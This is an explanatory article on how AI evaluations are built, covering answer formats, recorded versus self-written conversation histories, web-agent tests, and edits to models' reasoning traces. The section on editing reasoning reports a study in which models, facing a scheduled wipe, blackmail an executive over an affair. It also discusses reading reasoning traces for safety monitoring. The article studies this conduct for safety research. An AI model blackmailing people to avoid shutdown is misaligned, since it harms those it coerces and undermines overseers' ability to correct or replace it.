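|---|---|
| Rank the supplied answers by probability | 0.07 |
| Choose from options shown together | 0.26 |
| Accept or reject each option separately | 0.43 |
| Have a large model judge the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Have a model compare the free answer with the correct one | 0.97–0.98 |

Ranking answers by probability shows almost nothing about which problems this model can solve. The model can work through a problem first when it answers freely, but not when a tester ranks answers by probability, so human wording is not necessarily the cause.

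Models usually score higher when given answer options. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, reports that GPT-5.4 got 55.5% of 200 items right with options and 45.0% without. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that scores on undamaged inputs fell from about 90% to 66% without options for two models that handle text, images and sound. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five models both ways on questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases the model was right only with options, and in 6% only without them. Options can also mislead models, as on one item that all five answered correctly without options but four got wrong with them, choosing a more dramatic answer.

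The options alone can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, some written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, compared with 10% by chance. Adding machine-written wrong options therefore made the correct ones easier to recognise relative to chance.

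In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) isolated the effect of multiple-choice options by changing when models saw them. They tested 27 models on 15 collections of questions, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. When a model reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose one immediately, its multiple-choice score still predicted its free-answer performance well.

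*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), a study of video questions, seems to contradict this. AI agents searched the videos without seeing the options and saw them only when choosing the final answer. Across 18 combinations of agent and test, scores stayed within 3.4 points of those on ordinary multiple choice. Most of the advantage of multiple choice therefore came from choosing an answer, not from a better search.

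Grading may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Raman and colleagues used short answers that a program could check, whereas Piercy and colleagues had language models grade descriptions of videos. On EgoSchema, one of their tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% when given answer options, but two judges accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its free answers. When another model matched those answers to the nearest option, 73.9% were correct. Matching is lenient because a vague answer may still be closest to the right option, but strict grading evidently accounts for much of the EgoSchema gap. On LVBench, a test with long videos, matching gave 67.7% and multiple choice gave 84.1%, so a substantial gap remained.

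The options are part of the prompt, like a user's question, and the model still writes its own answer, so these gaps don't measure what happens when a model continues human-written text. By contrast, the forced pronoun experiment offers no options and supplies human German in place of the system's output. To study the wording of options separately, a tester could have the tested model rewrite them without changing their content.

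Translation researchers have also begun to show models both candidates at once. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) asked 12 models to pick the correct French sentence from DiscEvalMT pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o averaged 84% on the development items for pronouns. Their measure of inconsistency implies about 96% in one order and 72% in the other. The difference almost disappeared when they prompted the model to reason step by step. Such order effects don't arise when a tester scores each translation separately.

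### Grading free answers

Ataee and colleagues also had the models write the translations, and graded them with general measures of similarity to the reference. The best models reached about 92% on one of these measures, COMET. A single wrong pronoun barely changes the score of an otherwise good sentence, so the 92% is not the share of pronouns the models got right. Testing pronoun accuracy requires a more specific check.

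A language model can grade free-form answers to questions that have one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had people grade answers to science and general knowledge questions, which took more than a minute per answer. Recent models given the correct answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Testing with a model grader cost no more overall than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer responses when they had options. They often solved the problem first and then went through the options if their answer wasn't among them.

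Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer, and other questions don't make clear how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the items for such reasons, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. They also point out that their method doesn't suit translation, where many outputs can be correct.

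The choice of judge can also affect the score. In *OVO-S-Bench*, two judges agreed on 96% of decisions about whether an answer was fully correct, so their average scores could differ by at most 4 points. Piercy and colleagues found differences of up to 11.9 points between two judges, although repeating the grading with the same judge hardly changed the result. Their judges rated each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer needed at least 80 to pass, so a small difference in strictness could change whether many answers passed. Partial credit avoids a hard cut-off, but the tester must then decide how much a partly correct answer is worth. In *OVO-S-Bench*, 20% of the free answers were partly correct.

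Multiple-choice tests also have scoring problems. When Piercy and colleagues withheld the videos from one test, the test's official scoring program gave the model 17.3%, while a more tolerant program gave the same responses 50.8%. The official program rejected letters in brackets, and the model had bracketed most of its answers.

Switching to free answers changes the order of the models on some tests but not on others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of multiple-choice and free answers from six chatbots. The chatbots scored higher when given options, but broadly the same chatbots did better in both formats. On the general knowledge and science questions that Chandak and colleagues used, several models changed places. A tester who needs only a ranking can compare the two formats on a sample before grading all the free answers.

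### Why some researchers still convert writing tests into ranking tests

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) converted a writing test, ctxPro, into a ranking test. The original test comes from *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) and collects subtitle sentences whose translation depends on earlier ones. For example, the French translation of "I just figured you need to know. And now you do" needs a verb meaning "know" where English has only "do".

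To find out which attention heads help a model use such information, Maka and colleagues changed one head at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. An attention head is a part of the network that controls how much each token draws on other tokens. A complete search of EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that can translate, would need 13,440 runs of the pronoun test and about 5,800 hours on a graphics processor, even though ranking only requires the model to read finished sentences.

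Ranking also gives the researchers a signal for each token, which a pass or fail on a freely written sentence does not. The correct and wrong versions differ at a known place, so the researchers can compare the two probabilities there and calculate how a small change in each head would affect the difference. They then test only the most promising heads, which reduces the computing time to 175 hours.

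However, the ranking version is less realistic. Maka and colleagues made faulty translations by replacing the correct word with correct words from other items, without checking that the replacements fit the grammar. Müller and colleagues had taken care to avoid ungrammatical alternatives, because a model can reject them without using the earlier sentences. Maka and colleagues adjusted the number of wrong versions to keep the test difficult, but this doesn't ensure that each one is plausible.

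The model also reads human translations of the earlier sentences, so the results show which heads matter after human-written text. After further training of one head, a smaller EuroLLM's accuracy in ranking the German pronoun items rose by 2.7 points. General quality scores for the translations it wrote hardly changed, but they are too coarse to show whether it wrote more pronouns correctly. When writing these translations, the model still continued from a human translation of the preceding sentence.

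## Conversations and multi-step tasks with recorded or self-written history

In a conversation, the next question depends on the last answer, whereas the source text in a translation test stays the same whatever the system writes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, give the example of a recorded conversation that opens with "What was Frenzal Rhomb's first song?" The person answering names "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" If the tested model replies that it can't answer the opening question, the tester can put either the person's answer or the model's into the context, but neither is satisfactory. Using the person's answer means the model's failure is missing from the context for every later turn, and using the model's answer leaves "it" with nothing to refer to. The same problem arises with agents, which are models that carry out a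 task through a series of actions, because the page an agent sees next depends on the button it has just pressed.

A tester can build the history in three basic ways:

| Kind of history | Earlier questions | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | From the record | From the record |
| Self-written | From the record | From the tested model |
| Live | From someone reacting to the model | From the tested model |

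### Recorded, self-written and live conversations compared

Li and colleagues compared all three on QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a passage that only the other person can see. They tested four systems, which either copy an answer from the passage or say that the passage doesn't contain one. For the live test, paid annotators held 1,446 conversations with the systems, covering 100 of the passages, and other annotators checked the answers.

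| System | Recorded history (F1) | Self-written history (F1) | Self-written, repaired questions (F1) | Live (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9% |

F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the recorded one, so many good answers that the annotators accepted get lower scores. The live figures are therefore all higher, and only the order of the systems is comparable. GraphFlow beat BERT when the history contained human answers but lost to it in live conversation. ExCorD's 2.3-point lead over HAM almost disappeared in live conversation as well.

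Part of the reversal comes from the questions people asked. Of their questions to GraphFlow, 20.6% had no answer in the passage, compared with 34.6% of their questions to BERT. Li and colleagues explain that when a system offers more answers, right or wrong, people have more to follow up on. GraphFlow was right on 83.2% of the answerable questions and 72.5% of the unanswerable ones, while BERT was right on 75.9% and 95.2%. If 20.2% of the questions to each system had been unanswerable, as in QuAC, GraphFlow would have scored 81.0% and BERT 79.8%, the same order as with the recorded history.

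However, GraphFlow also came last with self-written history, where every system gets the same questions. It recognised 59.3% of the unanswerable questions when it read human answers, but only 33.0% when it read its own. BERT's share fell much less, from 68.1% to 61.4%. Testing with human answers had hidden a weakness in GraphFlow, much as testing with human-written German hid one in Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's weaker translation system.

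### Repairing questions that no longer make sense

Some of the drop with self-written history comes from flaws in the test. In 100 conversations with the model ExCorD, Li and colleagues found that 23% of the recorded questions became invalid once the model's answers replaced the human ones. In 44% of these cases, a pronoun or a phrase such as "the festival" no longer referred to anything. In 39%, the question didn't fit the conversation, for instance because it mentioned something nobody had brought up. In the remaining 17%, the question still made sense but had a different correct answer.

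Their repair for the lost references uses a program that identifies what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. The program processes each question twice, once with the human answers before it and once with the model's own. If the results differ, the program replaces the phrase with the name it stood for in the original conversation. For example, "How did it fare?" becomes "How did Punch in the Face fare?" In a manual check, 72% of the questions the program flagged were invalid, and it found 72% of all the invalid questions.

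The repair changed no system's score by more than 1.4 points, which isn't surprising, since only about 10% of all questions had lost a reference. All the tests with self-written history ranked the systems in the same order as live conversation, with or without the repair. The repaired version agreed best with the live results for most pairs of systems. It did better than a version with questions that people had rewritten to stand alone, because those questions were longer and added information to the context.

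For individual passages, every automatic method agreed with the live test on which of two systems was better less than 70% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be chance, because each system had only about three live conversations per passage. The method therefore seems adequate for ranking these four systems, but less so for finding the conversations where a particular system fails.

### When errors in the history cause more errors

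A self-written history also contains the model's mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task for which the model needs neither knowledge nor a plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running sum and reports the result.

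Suppose "apple" is 12, "chair" is −5 and "river" is 30. After "apple" and "chair" the correct total is 7, but the model answers 9. If the next word is "river", the correct total is 37. Sinha and colleagues still count 39 as a correct turn, because the model added 30 to its previous answer. Their turn accuracy therefore measures new mistakes and leaves out old ones carried forward.

The test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce this result, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. The growing length of the context or the errors in it could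 have caused the drop.

To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones written by a program, and they set the share that were wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length stayed the same and any difference had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so the models showed self-conditioning.

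Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but were no better at handling errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct. Their accuracy declined as the share of errors in the history rose. A test that supplies a correct history at every turn would therefore not reveal this weakness, as in the invented example where accuracy was 99% on clean contexts and 92% on the model's own contexts.

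However, the histories were artificial. An answer in this task is a number in a fixed format, so the program's wording can hardly have differed from the model's, but its errors may have been different. A model's own errors might come in clusters or be small addition mistakes, and a strong model may never reach the higher error rates the researchers set. The experiment shows that errors in the history can cause further errors, but it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses this way in ordinary use.

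Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models, which write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at a task instead of producing the most likely continuation of a text. Another is that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context, so they start each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the errors increased.

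Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns also helped it keep going for longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. Instructing models to check their previous answers helped Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context. Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while checking.

The evidence is weaker for more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action, rather than because the mistake is in its history. Distinguishing these causes requires running the agent with a changed history.

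### Changing or removing the model's own turns

An error in the history can persist even if the model makes no new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on processing 400 records in a row and numbering each one, while its own answers stayed in its history. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. In another experiment, Serval changed one answer in the history so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' measure would count these steps as correct, because each adds one to the previous number. A tester who wants to know whether the final total is right has to score it separately.

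A reminder of the correct number before each later message restored the correct count within two steps in every run, but other added text made the count worse. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and a repeat on a second computer gave the same result. A list of the codes the model had already seen, which should have been useful, also made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. The blocks had no clear effect on how well the model added up the numbers within a record. Short, tidy test conversations could miss such failures even if the model writes its own history, because in real use the model's text alternates with documents and other material.

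In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the assistant's earlier replies from 350 real chat conversations and had four models respond again to each user message after the first. A GPT-5 judge compared these responses with ones the same model wrote with the full history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it, and sometimes better, partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. Deleting everything before the current message lowered quality substantially.

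Most of these comparisons used recorded replies written by other models. Huang and colleagues then repeated some of the comparisons with each model's own replies in the history. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with the full history than with only the user's messages when the replies were recorded, but worse when the replies were their own. The differences are small, though, and when the judge read only the final answers and not the reasoning, DeepSeek did slightly better with the full history.

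A model's earlier replies can pass errors or unwanted details on to later ones, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for a different method instead, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label GPT-5.2's responses, and it found context pollution in 104 of 729 turns, or about 14%.

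To check whether length was the cause, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The errors disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. That makes length an unlikely cause, but the result was almost certain in advance, because a response can't carry over code that is no longer in the context. Rerunning the flagged turns with the original history would have shown how many of the errors recur.

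### When the record and the world disagree

Correcting the history helps in the running-sum task because the total exists only in the conversation. Agents, however, also change things outside the conversation, such as entries in a database, and correcting the text doesn't undo those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting an agent's history while those changes remain.

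In the main experiment, agents filled in a planning grid by looking up values. The researchers saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value and restored each one exactly, with the error still in the grid. They then edited the agent's record and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from it. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

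| Record that the new agent reads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, with a neutral note added | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note that names the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as the correct one | 44% |

The rewritten record contained the correct value, yet the agents did worse than with no edit. They may have treated the square as finished and not returned to it, but this would explain only part of the loss, most of which was on other squares. Unlike the rewritten entry, the helpful note comes from the user, states that work remains and leaves the error visible, so the experiment doesn't isolate truthfulness as the cause. Also, 71% of the runs used all 24 permitted steps, and some might have recovered with more steps.

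A second experiment changed the world as well as the record. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had written to a database. They either kept or undid the change, and the record reported either success or failure. The figures are the share of tasks that the two models went on to complete:

| State of the database | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
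|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 28% | 45% |
| Change kept | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the report was true. With six more models included, the pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight. The two reports also differed in wording and detail, which may account for some of the effect.

Most of the models were continuing another model's history, so the exact figures may not hold for an agent that continues its own. Regardless of the figures, anyone who gives an agent a corrected or recorded history has to make the files, databases and web pages match it. Otherwise the test may measure how the agent copes with a false record.

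### How quickly a recorded agent run stops being valid

Even an accurate record describes only what happened after one series of actions. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how long such a record remains valid after another model takes over. This matters for systems that switch between cheap and expensive models during a task, because testers often use recorded runs to estimate the effect of a switch.

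Gonuguntla used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on software repair tasks. One model worked to the end of a task. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the situation at 30% or 70% of the way through and let either the same model or the other one continue. The table shows how much of the rest of the recorded run the new run repeated, on average, before its first different action:

| Model that made the record | Point of the switch | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
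|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| 4 billion | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| 14 billion | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, at least 92% of the recorded steps no longer applied. Interpreting this figure requires the "same model" column, because the smaller model often failed to repeat its own run even with greedy decoding. Gonuguntla attributes this to the software and number format used to run the model. A recorded run therefore does not always match what the same model would do next time.

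The measure is strict because it counts commands with the same effect as different if they are worded differently. The consequences for final results are less certain, because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so the only evidence is five cases. Recorded runs wrongly predicted failure for all three switches that led to success, and success for two that failed.

### Web agents on recorded and live sites

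Tests of web agents allow a more direct comparison of recorded and live use. *Mind2Web* (2023) introduced a collection of over 2,000 tasks, with saved copies of the web pages and the actions people took on them, such as clicking a button or typing a date. At each step, the tester shows the agent the saved page and compares the agent's action with the person's. The next page comes from the person's path, whatever the agent does.

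Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, ran several agents on 90 of these tasks in both a recorded test and a live test. They updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked on the live sites. In the recorded test, a task counted as completed only if all the agent's actions matched the person's recorded actions, or all but one under a more lenient rule. In the live test, a person watched and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

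| Agent | Live | Recorded, no mismatch allowed | Recorded, one mismatch allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct (with GPT-4V) | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct, with people locating the buttons | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks under the strict rule and 34 on live sites. Zheng and colleagues explain that a task often has several good solutions, while the record contains only one. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a harmless difference from the record. Its agent clicks on a text field before typing, but the next recorded step is typing, so the test marks the click as wrong.

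Allowing one mismatch still underestimates SeeAct, and it gives FLAN-T5 almost three times the score it earned on live sites. After a mismatch, the recorded test puts the agent back on the person's path, whereas on a live site the agent has to find its own way back. The lenient rule also ranks FLAN-T5 well above SeeAct, but SeeAct did better on live sites. FLAN-T5 and GPT-4 change places too, but their live scores differ by only four tasks, so that reversal could be chance.

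The comparison changes both the scoring rule and the history, so it can't separate their effects. A person could separate them by judging whether each action in the recorded test was reasonable, even if it differed from the record. Any remaining gap would then come mostly from differences in the pages and earlier actions the agent sees.

Records of websites also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were impossible or had outdated solutions. They built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge six agents, all now old. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, and the other four completed about 30%. Using live sites does not make a test realistic if its tasks are unrealistic. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager,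 another test on live sites, but Xue and colleagues found that a simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of its tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

### What more realistic histories cost

Between repaired questions and live use lies a further option, the simulated user, in which a second model plays the person and reacts to what the tested model says. In order of realism, the four options compare as follows:

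| Option | Control | Repeatability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | High: all models read the same history | High, apart from sampling | Low once the record exists |
| Own history with repaired questions | Medium: same questions, different histories | Fairly high, if the repair program stays the same | Low to medium: the model must write every turn in order |
| Simulated user | Medium: the tester sets the user's goal but not each message | Medium: both models vary, and new versions may behave differently | Medium: two models per conversation |
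| Live use | Low: people and websites react in their own ways | Low | High: people's time, or long runs on live sites |

The order is only approximate. Recorded conversations with real users, like those replayed in some safety tests, can contain more realistic requests than a simulated user produces, even though the later user messages respond to another model's replies. A simulated user responds to the tested model, but not always as a person would. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, reports that assistant models playing users tend to be too cooperative and too uniform in style. This makes agents look more capable than they are, and the size of the error varies between demographic groups and dialects. Testers can estimate this error by having people hold a sample of the same conversations.

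Live testing limits which tasks can be used and requires human supervision. Zheng and colleagues excluded tasks that required a login and had a person watch for harmful actions, such as placing an order. To judge outcomes, Xue and colleagues had at least two people assess every run, then developed an automatic judge that agreed with them about 85% of the time. With the best general-purpose model, the judge's success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of agents with similar scores.

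*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports the cost of running agents on Online-Mind2Web. One agent with GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the 300 tasks for $171, or about 57 cents per task. Another with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.3% for $1,610, or $5.37 per task. At scores near 40%, the standard error with 300 tasks is about 2.8 points, so a single run of each agent can't establish which is better. Repeating the runs reduces the error due to the agents' own variation, but it multiplies the cost, and the websites may change between runs.

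## Tests that edit a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace becomes part of the context for the answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading the traces, but the traces are less informative if the written steps don't affect the answer. A model may give a reason that didn't influence its decision, or reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Testers therefore change a step and let the model continue, to learn whether the step affects the answer or whether the model notices an error. The test result can depend on the source of the new text.

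### Two ways to change a step

The simpler method inserts text from outside:

1. Let the model solve a problem, and save the trace.
2. Cut the trace at a chosen step.
3. Add or substitute a sentence that a person, a program or another model wrote.
4. Let the model continue from there, several times if it samples its output.
5. Compare the answers with those that follow the unedited step.

The inserted sentence is a prefill that the tested model might never have written. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which stud, at the level of single tokens, how one choice can change an outcome. They tested only alternatives to which the model, GPT-3.5, gave a sufficiently high probability. For example, if a story begins "Billy woke up in a", forcing the word "coconut" would change the story, but the model is far more likely to choose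 between words such as "hotel" and "spaceship".

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply the same idea to whole sentences:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence under study.
2. Let the model write 100 continuations, each of which begins with a new sentence.
3. Set aside those whose first sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Let the model write 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.
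5. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

Calculations changed the answer most when the trace was interrupted and the model had to answer at once, a quicker test than resampling. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more, because an early plan can determine which calculations follow.

If the trace lacks the kind of sentence a tester wants to study, such as an expression of doubt, the tester can sample many sentences from the model at the chosen point and keep those with the intended meaning.

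### Handwritten and resampled sentences compared

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. At five influential points in each trace, they inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns. These sentences were handwritten, copied from another model's trace, copied from a different trace by the same model, or resampled at that point.

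The first three kinds mostly had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rate by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. The pattern was the same in a similar scenario about whistleblowing and at randomly chosen points in the blackmail traces. A tester who used only handwritten sentences could therefore have concluded that doubt hardly affects the decision.

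The researchers also checked what happened immediately after each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
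| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the difference in outcomes must come from what the new plan was or from what happened later. The new plan was not always better. In one trace, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to abandon a technical way of stopping the wipe and exploit the affair instead. In mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often, although resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

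A model makes the same predictions from the same text regardless of its source, so resampled sentences must work better because of what they say and how well they fit the context. For example, after a passage about someone who might have the executive's passcode, a resampled sentence read "However, that's speculative," whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. Sentences from the same model's other traces did no better than handwritten ones, so being written by the same model is not enough to make a sentence more effective. Even sentences that an AI agent composed with access to the model's probabilities were less effective than resampled ones.

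### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know how an expression of doubt affects the chance that a trace ends in a threat. At the chosen point, 8% of the sentences the model draws express doubt, so the tester draws 1,250 sentences to get 100 of them. The tester then picks 100 of the other sentences at random and lets the model continue once from each. The counts are invented:

| Next sentence | Continuations | Ending in a threat |
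|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | 100 | 41 |
| Anything else | 100 | 60 |

The estimated effect is a drop of 19 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41\times0.59}{100}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}}\approx 0.069$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 14 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 33 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 continuations in each group.

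The model sampled both groups from the same context, so the comparison works like a randomised experiment. However, it measures the effect of everything in the doubtful sentences, some of which may also mention a risk or suggest another plan.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With *p*(*a*) as the share of outcome *a* after the original sentence and *p*′(*a*) its share after the alternatives, the divergence is

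$$\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

If the doubtful sentence is the original, the example gives 0.073. The measure doesn't show whether threats became more or less common. It also can't be negative, so chance alone raises it above zero. Two groups of 100 with the same true rate would differ by about 0.01 on average.

Testing every sentence in a trace can also produce false positives. If none of 144 sentences had any effect, about seven would still appear to have one at the 95% level. A tester who picks out the most influential sentence should measure its effect again with newly sampled continuations.

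### The same error as the model's own or the user's

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's turn already contains the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. If *A*<sub>own</sub> and *A*<sub>user</sub> are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer, the "blind spot" is

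$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, it averaged 64.5%. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Source of the errors | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, errors made by rule | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, errors written by GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
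| Harder mathematics, real errors by another model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because the example answers typically used to train chat models contain almost no corrections, while those for reasoning models contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

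The two versions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether the model has to reply. It has to reply after the user's message, but it can stop after its own completed answer. "Wait" makes stopping less likely, which may be part of why it works. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation.

### Whether an inserted error can stand for a natural one

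The inserted errors are also much easier to correct than the models' own. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the inserted errors in school mathematics when they appeared in the user's turn. It corrected only 9.9% of errors from its own solutions when they were shown the same way, or 12.4% without the two hardest sources of problems. Across two collections, three small models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors. These errors were probably harder than average, because the models had already left them uncorrected. Tsui chose inserted errors because the models often know how to correct them, and says that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

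Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took more care to imitate natural errors. They studied the mistakes that small models made when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles, then wrote a program to produce similar ones. For multiplication, the program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of natural errors when given 10,000 tries at each. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to announce and correct the program's errors, then cut traces just after the first error and let the trained models continue. The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct traces.

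| Model and task | Measure | Program's errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Training on the program's errors may partly explain why the gap is so large. But even an inserted error that looks natural can be at a step where the model wouldn't make one. The program puts a wrong digit at a random step, where the model may be able to calculate the correct one. When the model makes an error itself, it may get the same result if it repeats the calculation. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it wrote the same wrong step again.

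Errors written by a language model aren't necessarily realistic. In early trials by Wu and colleagues, models often wrote implausible errors or stated in the text that they were making a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives every model the same arithmetic error for each question. This makes the models easier to compare, but the error may be one that none of them would make.

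To measure how often a model recovers from its own errors, a tester can apply Wu and colleagues' procedure to the model's own traces, cutting each one after its first natural error. The sample should include both errors the model later corrected and errors it didn't. The tester needs a reliable way to check every step, which is easy for multiplication but hard for most other tasks.

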